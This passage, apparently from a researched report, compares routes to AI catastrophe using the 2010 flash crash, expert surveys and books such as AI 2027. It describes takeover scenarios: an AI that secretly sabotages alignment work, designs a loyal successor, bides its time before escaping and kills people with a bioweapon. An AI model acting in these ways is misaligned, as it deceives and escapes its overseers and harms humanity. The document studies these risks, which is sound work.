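| Wages | Wages take a shrinking share of national income as AI spreads | Displaced workers find other jobs and the share holds steady |
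| Government | States that depend less on taxing wages start to ignore voters | They remain as responsive as before |
| Delegated work | Organisations want to take work back from AI and can't | They take it back at a reasonable cost |
| Advice | People keep following AI against their own interests | They notice and change their habits |

So far there is early, inconclusive evidence about the first and last rows. The government row is the most important, because the theory depends on institutions losing their reasons to serve people. Researchers could start studying it by checking whether public spending and policy follow voters' wishes less closely in places where AI has replaced more workers.

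### The flash crash of 2010

The best record of cascading failure comes from a stock market, because exchanges log every trade. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators investigated and described the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

Prices had been falling all day because of fears about Greek debt. In the main market for futures on the S&P 500, a share index, the value of offers to buy had more than halved since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company began using an automated program to sell $4.1 billion of these futures. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price.

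High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume without bringing in new buyers. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the selling program would aim to sell 900. If fast traders raised the volume to 50,000 by passing the same contracts around, it would aim to sell 4,500.

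The futures price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes before an automatic safeguard stopped futures trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to rise. The panic had meanwhile spread to individual shares, some of which traded for a cent and others for $100,000. By about 3 p.m. most prices were close to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the trades made at the most extreme prices.

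The programs followed fairly simple rules and were much less capable than modern AI. Each did roughly what its owners intended, but together they caused a crash that no owner wanted. This supports one part of the accumulative hypothesis, that a shock can do more damage to a weakened system. A few months earlier, the same company had made a sale of similar size over more than five hours without a crash.

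The recovery is evidence against the other part, that the collapse would be permanent. But the market had advantages that a whole society might lack. The exchange could pause trading for a few seconds without hurting anyone, and regulators could cancel trades afterwards. Investors outside the cascade still had money and a good idea of what the shares were worth. Pausing a hospital's electricity supply to let its systems recover could kill patients, and those deaths could not be reversed.

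Safeguards can also cause trouble. Regulators responded to the crash by introducing automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. On 24 August 2015 a sharp fall set off nearly 1,300 of these pauses, and traders then struggled to price funds that held the paused shares, a problem the designers of the rules hadn't expected.

### What the records leave out

Public databases of incidents, which are often used to count AI's harms, depend on what journalists and companies report. The AI Incident Database lists the Minab strike as a single incident with two reports attached, and describes the involvement of Maven and Claude as "alleged". The OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) covers the same strike in an AI-generated summary of press coverage. Entries that draw on the same news stories are not independent evidence. The reported number of deaths also varies, with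 Crootof giving at least 175. A rise in recorded incidents could mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people are using it or that journalists are paying more attention.

Some harms are nearly impossible for outsiders to see. Anthropic could see the Chinese espionage campaign because the hackers used its service. A group that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would leave the developer no record, and a company that noticed misuse could keep quiet about it. According to Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, even the American military has no way of knowing whether it used AI in particular strikes.

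Near misses are even easier to overlook. The public learned about the Chinese ship months later, and only because anonymous sources spoke to CNN. American pilots can report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, which has helped investigators find dangers before anyone died. Militaries have no comparable public system for AI, so outsiders can't tell how many similar close calls there have been.

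A few years without a catastrophe do little to distinguish a small risk from a very large one when the catastrophe can happen only once. About four years have passed since ChatGPT brought language models into wide use. If the chance of an AI catastrophe had been 1% a year, the world would have had a 96% chance of getting through those years safely. At 10% a year, it would still have had a 66% chance. This applies to both a sudden takeover and a permanent worldwide dictatorship, and neither would necessarily produce smaller incidents first.

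## What experts say about the likelihood of each route

AI has not been in use long enough to show how likely each route to catastrophe is, so researchers have asked specialists. Their answers are opinions about events that have never happened, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Surveys can still show whether specialists take only one route seriously.

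### The 2020 survey of scenarios

In August 2020, researchers sent an online survey to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The researchers asked them to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and say how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, had caused it.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and little of what people value survives |
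| Influence-seeking systems | Training accidentally produces several AI systems that seek influence, and people die out or permanently lose all control of the future |
| Measurable goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence |
| War | AI worsens a war between people, who cause the catastrophe deliberately, for example with nuclear weapons |
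| Misuse | Someone causes the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI, outside a war of that kind |

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". The superintelligence scenario is very close to the standard story of sudden takeover. At least three-quarters of the answers for it were 20% or lower, while anyone who thought it was the only plausible path should have given it nearly 100%.

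The respondents disagreed widely about which scenarios were likely. Nearly two-thirds of them gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, but every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. They also had little confidence in their own estimates. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (the kind of certainty people have about a fair die).

Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. They could have done so without coming to doubt a fast takeoff. Most of the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and people who learn of new ways for things to go wrong have to assign less probability to the old ones. Some may also have decided that another catastrophe would probably happen first.

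### What the averages conceal

The medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, although each person's probabilities should total 100%. This is normal when people disagree. Suppose three researchers divide 100% among three scenarios, and each gives 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the others. The median for every scenario is 10%, so the medians total only 30%. Someone who saw only those medians would wrongly conclude that nobody had a strong opinion.

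Means don't shrink in this way. In the 2020 survey, the mean was between 15% and 18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other". The means needn't total exactly 100% either, because respondents skipped any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

These means are close to an even split, which would give each of the six options about 17%. The survey's list may have influenced them, since people who are unsure often spread their probability over whatever options they are given. Three of the six options involved misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave those three a combined 50%, the same as an even split would. If the list had included two kinds of war and only one kind of misaligned AI, war would probably have received a higher share. But the list can't fully explain the results, since most individual answers were far from even.

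The scenarios also overlap. The researchers tried to separate them, for instance by excluding certain wars from misuse, but an army at war might rush an AI system into service and then lose control of it. That catastrophe would involve both a war and an AI takeover. The same problem affects *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a survey of language models instead of people. Its definition of malicious use includes deliberately spreading uncontrolled AI agents, so a sudden takeover that began this way could count as malicious use or as rogue AI.

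Another problem was the definition of an AI catastrophe, which covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this might include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases but could not tell whether respondents had understood this.

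The survey is best read as a record of opinion in 2020, when the most advanced language model was GPT-3 and the main papers on gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups were still five years from publication. Some of what respondents counted as "other" might be listed separately today. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey with the same scenarios, so we can't directly compare opinion then and now.

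### Interviews about takeover and speed

*Big Picture AI Safety* summarises interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. It refers readers to the 2020 survey for a more rigorous treatment. Seven of the experts accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. Four thought that a takeoff lasting months or less was likely, and one thought it unlikely. The interviewer didn't cover every subject with everyone, so the rest did not necessarily disagree. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky developed much of the standard takeover story, so the interviews may understate support for that story.

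Experts meant different things by "fast". David Krueger found it highly plausible that the world would go from fairly normal to having out-of-control superhuman AI in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra expected the change to take between several months and a couple of years. Besides self-improving AI, Krueger also thought that international tension might lead countries to abandon their safeguards, or that AI systems might quickly gain access to more computers or robots. An expert can therefore expect a sudden catastrophe that isn't caused by an intelligence explosion.

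Some interviewees considered other routes more likely. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%, and the chance that extreme inequality would become permanent at about 5%. Alex Turner thought AI might take over, but only because a person had told it to. Gillian Hadfield worried that banks and courts would come to depend on AI that didn't reliably follow social and legal rules. People might then stop trusting those institutions, and the economy could collapse. The collapse would be very hard to reverse, she thought, because nobody has a reliable way to rebuild trust. Her scenario is close to the accumulative hypothesis.

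### What specialists wanted to fund in 2026

A newer survey asked mainly about resources, although it is sometimes taken as a ranking of the routes. In February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting, questioned people who were due to attend, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Respondents rated whether people working on existential risks should devote more or fewer resources to each danger, from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more".

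AI-enabled human takeover had the highest average, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, a slight preference for less work. Respondents who expected AI to be able to do over 90% of 2025's jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected this later leaned towards less.

A danger can deserve more money without being more likely. Suppose misaligned AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and a human takeover has a 5% chance. If a thousand people already work on misaligned AI, ten more might reduce that risk by only 0.01 percentage points. If twenty people work on human takeovers, ten more might reduce that risk by 0.2 percentage points. A sensible funder would pay for work on human takeovers while still believing misaligned AI was twice as likely to cause a catastrophe.

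Several respondents explained their answers with reasons other than probability. One had focused on which problems were most neglected. Another wanted less work on AI-assisted bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it, and a third thought that politicians and the public might find human takeover easier to understand.

The survey included one probability question, about human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25%, with a range of 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI or divide the risk among routes. Respondents also disagreed about what the question meant. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human values still shaped it, even if people as they are today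 no longer existed.

In the online discussion of the results, a critic objected that the organisers had invited people who largely shared one outlook and recommended essays to them that argued for working on human takeover. The critic guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk. An organiser agreed that this had an effect but thought it was modest, because attendees' votes soon determined which essays were prominent and many people had probably answered before reading them.

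The critic also found the reference to changes "on the current margin" confusing. Someone who wants the whole field to grow can answer "more" for every danger, but someone who imagines a fixed budget has to cut one area to expand another. Answers from people who imagined a fixed budget could partly explain the slight preference for less work on misaligned AI. The much stronger result for human takeover is harder to explain this way, though the essays may have contributed to it.

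### Twenty-four risks by 2030

The broadest recent study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study began with 272 experts in September 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds by November.

Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk within their expertise. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once on the assumption that they would take practical, cost-effective measures. These are the average probabilities of catastrophe by 2030 for the risks closest to the routes discussed here:

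| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% |
| Races between companies or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The differences between these risks are too small to rank them reliably. The margin of error for weapons and cyberattacks, for example, runs from about 15% to 28%, which includes every other figure in the same column. The table does show that experts took misuse and concentrated power about as seriously as misaligned AI.

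The figures are high partly because the bar for a catastrophe was low. More than a million deaths qualified, but so did $100 billion in financial losses, which is about 0.1% of the world's yearly output. A worldwide computer failure could cost that much without killing many people. Other harms also qualified, including a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally severe, and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind for different risks.

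The categories also don't match the routes well. The category at the top of the table, dangerous capabilities, includes AI that can deceive people, design weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from a criminal, from misaligned AI or from an accident. An AI that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon could belong there or under weapons. No category corresponds to a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, so the study can't show how the experts would compare a sudden takeover with a slow one.

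The MIT AI Risk Initiative's online summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, leads with the finding that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those 18 chances were exactly 10% and independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of calculation. The risks are probably correlated, and a single disaster could count under several headings.

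The choice of experts may have raised the figures too. Some participants nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be unusually worried about them. Each person also rated only risks in their own area, so the estimate for centralised power comes from people who had chosen to learn about it. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, and centralised power second, with 24%. The two measures gave a similar order at the top, but excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern and only twentieth by severity.

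### What worries AI researchers most

Most people who build or study AI don't specialise in its dangers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked 4,260 people who had published AI papers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. The paper appeared in March 2026, but the answers date from June and July 2024, before many recent advances. The team sorted 3,718 written answers into topics, assigning up to three to each.

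| Topic | Share of answers | Most similar route |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Misuse |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% | Gradual disempowerment |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | AI takeover, sudden or slow |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% | Human takeover |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Mainly AI takeover |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Gradual disempowerment |
| International conflict | 0.2% | War |

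Many of these worries fall far short of catastrophe, since a researcher can fear unemployment without expecting people to lose control of the state. O'Donovan and colleagues take the small share for existential risk as evidence that long-term, speculative dangers get too much attention. But Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, notes that the figure of about 3% leaves out another group who worried about controlling advanced AI.

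We also can't infer much about probability from a person's greatest worry. Someone who thought AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of eliminating their own job might easily write "jobs". War came almost last here, but the 2020 specialists considered it about as likely as superintelligence to cause an existential catastrophe.

In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked a similar population for probabilities. According to *Big Picture AI Safety*, the machine-learning researchers who responded gave a median probability of 5% that human-level AI would have extremely bad effects, such as extinction. This is compatible with only 3.4% naming existential risk as their main worry, since most people worry more about something else than about a danger they consider 5% likely. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters,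 which they think hides uncertainty and leaves no room for other concerns.

The AI Impacts survey provides little evidence about which routes experts consider likely. In one question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent could give the same answer whether they expected a hostile superintelligence next year or a slow loss of influence over the next century.

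Experts who doubt that AI will go rogue may still worry about other routes to catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts and found two clusters of beliefs. In one, AI is a controllable tool that people can switch off, and in the other it is an agent that may resist control. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 37% thought that future AI would have no goals of its own, so some respondents must have held both opinions.

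This combination makes sense, because human takeover and misuse can happen even if AI is obedient. One of Field's respondents said the greatest misconception in the subject was that catastrophe would come from rogue AI instead of slowly accumulating damage to society. Another was more worried about unethical corporations than evil AI. Field didn't ask how likely each route was, though, and only about one in ten respondents worked on AI safety.

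### How the question changes the answer

Each of the main surveys seems to have a different winner, but they also asked different people different questions.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Time limit | Highest-ranked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario survey, 2020 | 75 safety and governance researchers | What caused an existential catastrophe, if one happened? | None | "Other scenarios" |
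| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 answers | 4,260 AI researchers | What worries you most? | None | Malicious use |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 answers | 272 experts on AI risks | How likely is each risk to kill a million people or do comparable harm? | 2030 | Dangerous capabilities |
| Summit survey, 2026 | 59 existential-risk specialists | What needs more resources? | None | AI-enabled human takeover |

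The period a survey covers can by itself reverse an expert's ranking of the routes. Suppose an expert believes that misuse has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophic AI-assisted attack each year from 2027, that a sudden takeover has a 0.2% chance each year from 2036, and that gradual disempowerment has a 10% chance of becoming permanent between 2070 and 2100. By the end of 2030, the attack has a 0.4% chance of having happened and the other two have none. By the end of 2100, the chances are about 7% for the attack, 12% for the sudden takeover and 10% for gradual disempowerment. The expert would therefore rank misuse first in a survey about the years to 2030 and last in one about the years to 2100.

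At the 2026 summit, the median respondent saw an even chance that AI able to do over 90% of jobs would exist by 2033, three years after the Delphi study's 2030 limit. That limit may therefore exclude much of what specialists fear most.

The threshold for counting a disaster as a catastrophe matters at least as much. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments have given catastrophes probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, compared with 10% or more for most of the risks in their own study. One reason for the gap is that a disaster had to kill about 800 million people to count in the tournament forecasts.

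Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. In the 2022 tournament, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at about 0.4%. The middle 90% of answers ran from roughly one in a million to 37%, excluding a few people who answered zero. Specialists know more about AI, though many chose the field because they were already worried. The superforecasters' better records don't cover events like extinction, which can happen at most once.

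The institute later spent eight weeks exploring why such people disagree, with 22 participants, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group gave a median probability of 20% to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12%, and neither group moved much towards the other. They were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, to which the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how complete it would be. A sceptic could reject a sudden takeover this century and still think there is a good chance that AI will eventually do terrible harm.

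## How firmly writing on AI catastrophe commits to one trajectory

Surveyed specialists assign probability to several routes, but most other people learn about AI catastrophe from books and scenarios. An author can devote a whole book to a route that they consider only somewhat likelier than the rest. Kasirzadeh argues that the literature has focused mostly on abrupt disasters caused by a superintelligence and has neglected slower possibilities. However, Kasirzadeh describes the abrupt view as historically dominant but not the only one, and cites four works from 2022 to 2024 as signs that the field is broadening.

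Someone can be nearly certain that AI will end in disaster and have little idea how or how fast it will happen. The charge that writers commit to one trajectory is therefore fair only if they are confident about how the disaster would unfold.

### Confident about the ending, less so about the route

In the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on sudden AI takeover, Bostrom warned that many of its points were probably wrong. He thought a takeoff lasting decades was unlikely, and most of the book concerns a single AI that gains a decisive strategic advantage. But one chapter covers worlds with many competing AI systems. In one of these worlds, competition fills the economy with efficient machines that have no conscious experience, which Bostrom compared to a Disneyland with no children. This could happen without anyone seizing power, and it resembles the gradual disempowerment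 that Kulveit and colleagues described eleven years later.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten, higher than for any other danger in the book, though he called the case for this risk the most speculative of the major risks. He discussed both nuclear weapons and climate change as possible existential risks, even though his definition of a catastrophe as a single decisive event seems to imply suddenness. Kasirzadeh points out that Ord himself contrasted nuclear weapons, which might cause a sudden disaster, with climate change, which is gradual. Ord also described permanent dystopias, including ones that a small group imposes and ones that nobody wants but competition produces. His one-in-ten figure is for unaligned AI, so a dictatorship that relied on obedient AI would presumably come under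 another of his listed risks.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are far more confident. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They are sure of the outcome but not of the path, and compare this to predicting that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go. They tell a story about an AI called Sable as an illustration, not a forecast. Even in this story, the AI takes longer than a week to win. It spreads an engineered disease, and people come to depend on AI for treatment and labour before Sable becomes a full superintelligence.

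The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional statement. It means that building superintelligence would kill everyone, which doesn't rule out other causes. The book doesn't try to rule them out either, so a reader could accept every argument in it and still think that an engineered pandemic or a war might come first.

People with high estimates of doom can also expect different routes to it. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of a Wikipedia list of experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. Yudkowsky's estimate is above 95%, while Christiano's and Hinton's are 50%, but Christiano's scenarios for AI disaster take years to unfold. The estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is 10 to 25%, but it includes deliberate misuse, so it covers more than one route.

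### The qualifications in AI 2027

The most influential recent version of the fast story is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain's AI systems take over its research and surpass people at everything by the end of 2027. China steals one of the models, which narrows OpenBrain's lead. Researchers then find signs that OpenBrain's best system is secretly sabotaging alignment work, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to slow down.

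*AI 2027* has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues development, the AI designs a successor loyal to itself, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and humans keep control, but only a very small group holds it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes these outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. So even in the better ending of the scenario that critics often treat as the standard story, a few people take over, or come close to doing so.

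Kokotajlo and colleagues present *AI 2027* as "one of many possible futures" and admit that predicting superhuman AI is impossible. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone in about a year. They thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can be much earlier than the median. If someone gives 2027 a 15% chance, every other year less, and the years after 2030 a combined 50%, 2027 is the most likely year but the event will probably happen later.

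Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team had to pick specific goals for its fictional AI, and he recalled giving that choice perhaps a 10 or 20% chance of being right. He put the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than half, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. His median estimate for the time from the automation of coding to superintelligence was two years, but he gave about a 20% chance to ten years or more.

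Lifland considered slow takeoffs plausible but harder to analyse and less pressing, because people could deal with them later. This is a reason to write about fast takeoffs even if they are neither the only danger nor the likeliest one. The reasoning is sound if people can respond later, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they could in the case of gradual disempowerment.

The plot is less sudden than its reputation suggests. In the race ending, more than two years pass between superintelligence and extinction. The AI stays in its datacentre and makes itself useful, because escaping would cut it off from most of the world's chips and might alert people to the danger. First the company's leaders and then the government let it make their decisions, and each country fears that a rival will gain an advantage by trusting AI more. The gain in intelligence is fast, but the transfer of power depends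 on competition and delegation, as it does in the slow stories.

The forecasts have moved in both directions since the scenario was published. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median date for AI better than top experts at nearly all mental work had moved from 2028 to about 2030. AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario, later reported an earlier date for a different milestone in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median for when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

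In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group estimates that the real world has been moving at 70 to 90% of the speed of the story. One of the story's predictions for mid-2026, that China would combine its AI projects into a single national effort, had apparently not come true. The group also corrected its growth model to include the time a company needs to train a new model after each improvement in its methods, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

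These revisions affect dates and speed much more than the basic plot. Kokotajlo still thinks events are roughly following the scenario. The group's next scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is explicitly "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it by ten years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the essay presents slower development as a way to reduce several dangers, including loss of control, concentrated power and mass unemployment. This list suggests that the group believes more than one thing could go wrong.

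### Three doctrines

Amadori and colleagues sorted the views of a wider set of writers into three doctrines. In the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence keeps control of it and can overpower everyone else. In the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence and die out or permanently lose their power. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of people's work without overturning the basic economic and political order.

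The split between the first two doctrines matters most for the claim that a sudden, uncontrollable superintelligence is the only plausible path to catastrophe. Proponents of both expect very fast progress and accept that an unaligned superintelligence would be impossible to control, but the two groups disagree on whether builders will solve the control problem in time. If the builders do solve it, the danger is that a ruler would have an unbeatable weapon. Amadori and colleagues add that the winning country might not stay stable, since an engineer who had hidden a backdoor in the system could turn it against the country's own government.

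The extinction doctrine also covers more than one path. In one, a single system cooperates until it can strike; in another, people gradually hand over control as AI replaces them in the economy and government. The sudden story is therefore one version of a broader view among writers who expect superintelligence to end badly.

The classification leaves out people who expect AI to contribute to a nuclear war without any superintelligence, and people who fear the slow build-up of damage that Kasirzadeh describes. Two of the four co-authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and this may help explain why superintelligence defines two of the three doctrines. The co-authors don't count how many experts subscribe to each doctrine, and they acknowledge that many hedge between them.

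### Do all routes lead to the same place?

A defender of the sudden-takeover story has a good reply to this variety, which is that earlier events would change when somebody builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, but not whether it happens. If terrorists used AI to kill ten million people in 2030, the survivors would still have chips, published research and rivals to worry about, so they would go on building better AI. A dictator who seized power with AI would want a more capable system too. If people gradually lost their influence, the machines that replaced them would presumably keep improving.

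*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post on MIRI's website, comes fairly close to treating a sudden, uncontrollable superintelligence as the only plausible path to catastrophe. It praises the AI 2027 scenario but calls the race ending the only realistic path presented there, because the slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". It also treats self-improvement as the core of the danger and dismisses arguments about whether AI has reached some named level of intelligence as missing the point. But rejecting one hopeful ending doesn't rule out other routes to disaster. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly agreed with this criticism of the slowdown ending. They said they had tried for some time to write a slowdown that didn't depend on solving alignment within months, but couldn't find one that seemed politically realistic.

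The argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that a slow start makes AI safe. If development never stops and each year carries some chance of an uncontrollable superintelligence, one will eventually appear. But something else can end the process first. Suppose that each year there is a 3% chance that an uncontrollable superintelligence takes over, a 1% chance that some other AI-related event causes an existential catastrophe, and a 2% chance that people stop development for good or make it permanently safe. In the long run, the chances of each happening first are in the ratio 3 to 1 to 2, so superintelligence takes over in 50% of futures, the other catastrophe happens in 17%, and humanity avoids both in 33%. A quarter of the existential catastrophes therefore come by another route, even though superintelligence would eventually have arrived if nothing else had intervened. The claim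 that superintelligence is the only plausible path would be true only if the 1% were zero or close to it.

Smaller catastrophes and a superintelligence are not mutually exclusive. A pandemic that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe whether or not a superintelligence followed, just as the First World War was a catastrophe even though a worse war came later.

Some disasters might also stop development. A war over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, could set AI back by years. A frightening accident could lead governments to ban further research. Someone who thinks development always continues can answer that factories can be rebuilt and that bans eventually fail. This is plausible under ordinary governments, but the argument is weakest if a human dictator takes over the world and enforces his rule with AI police. He would have a strong reason to forbid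 better AI, since anyone who built it could overthrow him, and he might be able to enforce the ban for centuries.

The convergence argument also depends on superintelligence being impossible, or nearly impossible, to control. Yudkowsky and Soares believe this about present methods, but even they leave open the possibility that better methods could work one day. If people do learn to control superintelligence, as the dominance doctrine assumes, it could lead to tyranny without any AI escaping.

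Finally, nothing in the argument implies suddenness. An uncontrollable superintelligence could arrive after forty years of steady progress, in a world that AI already runs. Someone who accepted the whole argument should conclude that preventing uncontrollable superintelligence is necessary for survival, but would need separate reasons to believe that it will arrive suddenly or that preventing it is enough.

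### What guests said on one podcast

Books by prominent authors may not be typical of the wider debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. Many guests on this interview podcast are technologists or scientists. The researchers used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them. A DeepSeek model and an Anthropic model did each task separately, then an OpenAI model compared their answers with the source and made the final choice. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them.

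The models sorted premises into five types: present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. For example, "no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs" is a factual premise, while "a self-modifying system can hide parts of its code outside itself" is a causal one. When a guest left out a step the argument needed, the models added it and marked it as implicit.

Of the conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired every pessimistic argument with every optimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker, and found that the conclusions truly contradicted each other in 82% of pairs. They then looked for the disagreements that produced the rest.

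| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

The guests made more factual claims than any other kind, but facts accounted for a much smaller share of their disagreements. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. LeCun thinks capability will arrive gradually and good AI systems will counter bad ones, as spam filters counter spam, while Yampolskiy thinks a superintelligence has to go wrong only once. Another year of incident reports would do little to settle this, because both men could accept every report and still disagree about what comes next.

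Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by the causal story behind them. The pessimists had 32 such stories. These are the eight with the most arguments behind them:

| Causal story | Arguments | Fast jump in ability? | Uncontrollable superhuman AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | 14 | Not stated | Yes |
| Technology in general outpaces human wisdom | 11 | Not stated | No |
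| Self-improving AI escapes control | 10 | Not stated | Probably |
| Rapid AI progress outpaces safety work | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| A few organisations use AI to control everyone else | 7 | Not stated | No |
| AI makes people obsolete and succeeds them | 7 | Not stated | Not necessarily |
| A gap in intelligence makes AI uncontrollable | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Complacency delays safety work | 6 | Not stated | No |

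Only two of the 32 stories explicitly include a fast jump to superhuman AI, and they account for 15 of the 115 arguments in the pessimists' catalogue, or 13%. Counting every story in which superhuman or self-improving AI escapes control, however quickly it develops, gives seven stories and 48 arguments, or 42% of the arguments. The other 25 include stories about autocrats with powerful AI, malicious individuals, military robots and people who forget how to run their own civilisation because machines do it for them.

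The true share of guests who had a sudden takeover in mind is probably higher than 13%. Someone who talks about a misaligned superintelligence may take a fast takeoff for granted and never mention it, and a summary of a few sentences leaves out much of an hour's conversation. The guests are also people one host found interesting, so their arguments aren't a representative sample of expert opinion. But the catalogue is good evidence that pessimists don't all tell the same story in public.

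Eight of the optimists' arguments rest on the view that AI is a tool and that any danger to civilisation comes from people who misuse it. Koçak and colleagues classify this as optimism about existential risk because it rejects the idea of AI with its own will, but someone who holds this view may still expect AI-assisted surveillance or war to do terrible harm. Other optimists argue that takeoff can't be fast because computing infrastructure takes years to build. This is an objection to the sudden scenario and has much less bearing on the others. Critics who focus mainly on the sudden scenario help keep it at the centre of the debate.

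### Routes in official texts

Governments and regulators have had to write lists of AI dangers, and those lists are noticeably broader than the standard story.

| Text | Dangers named |
|---|---|
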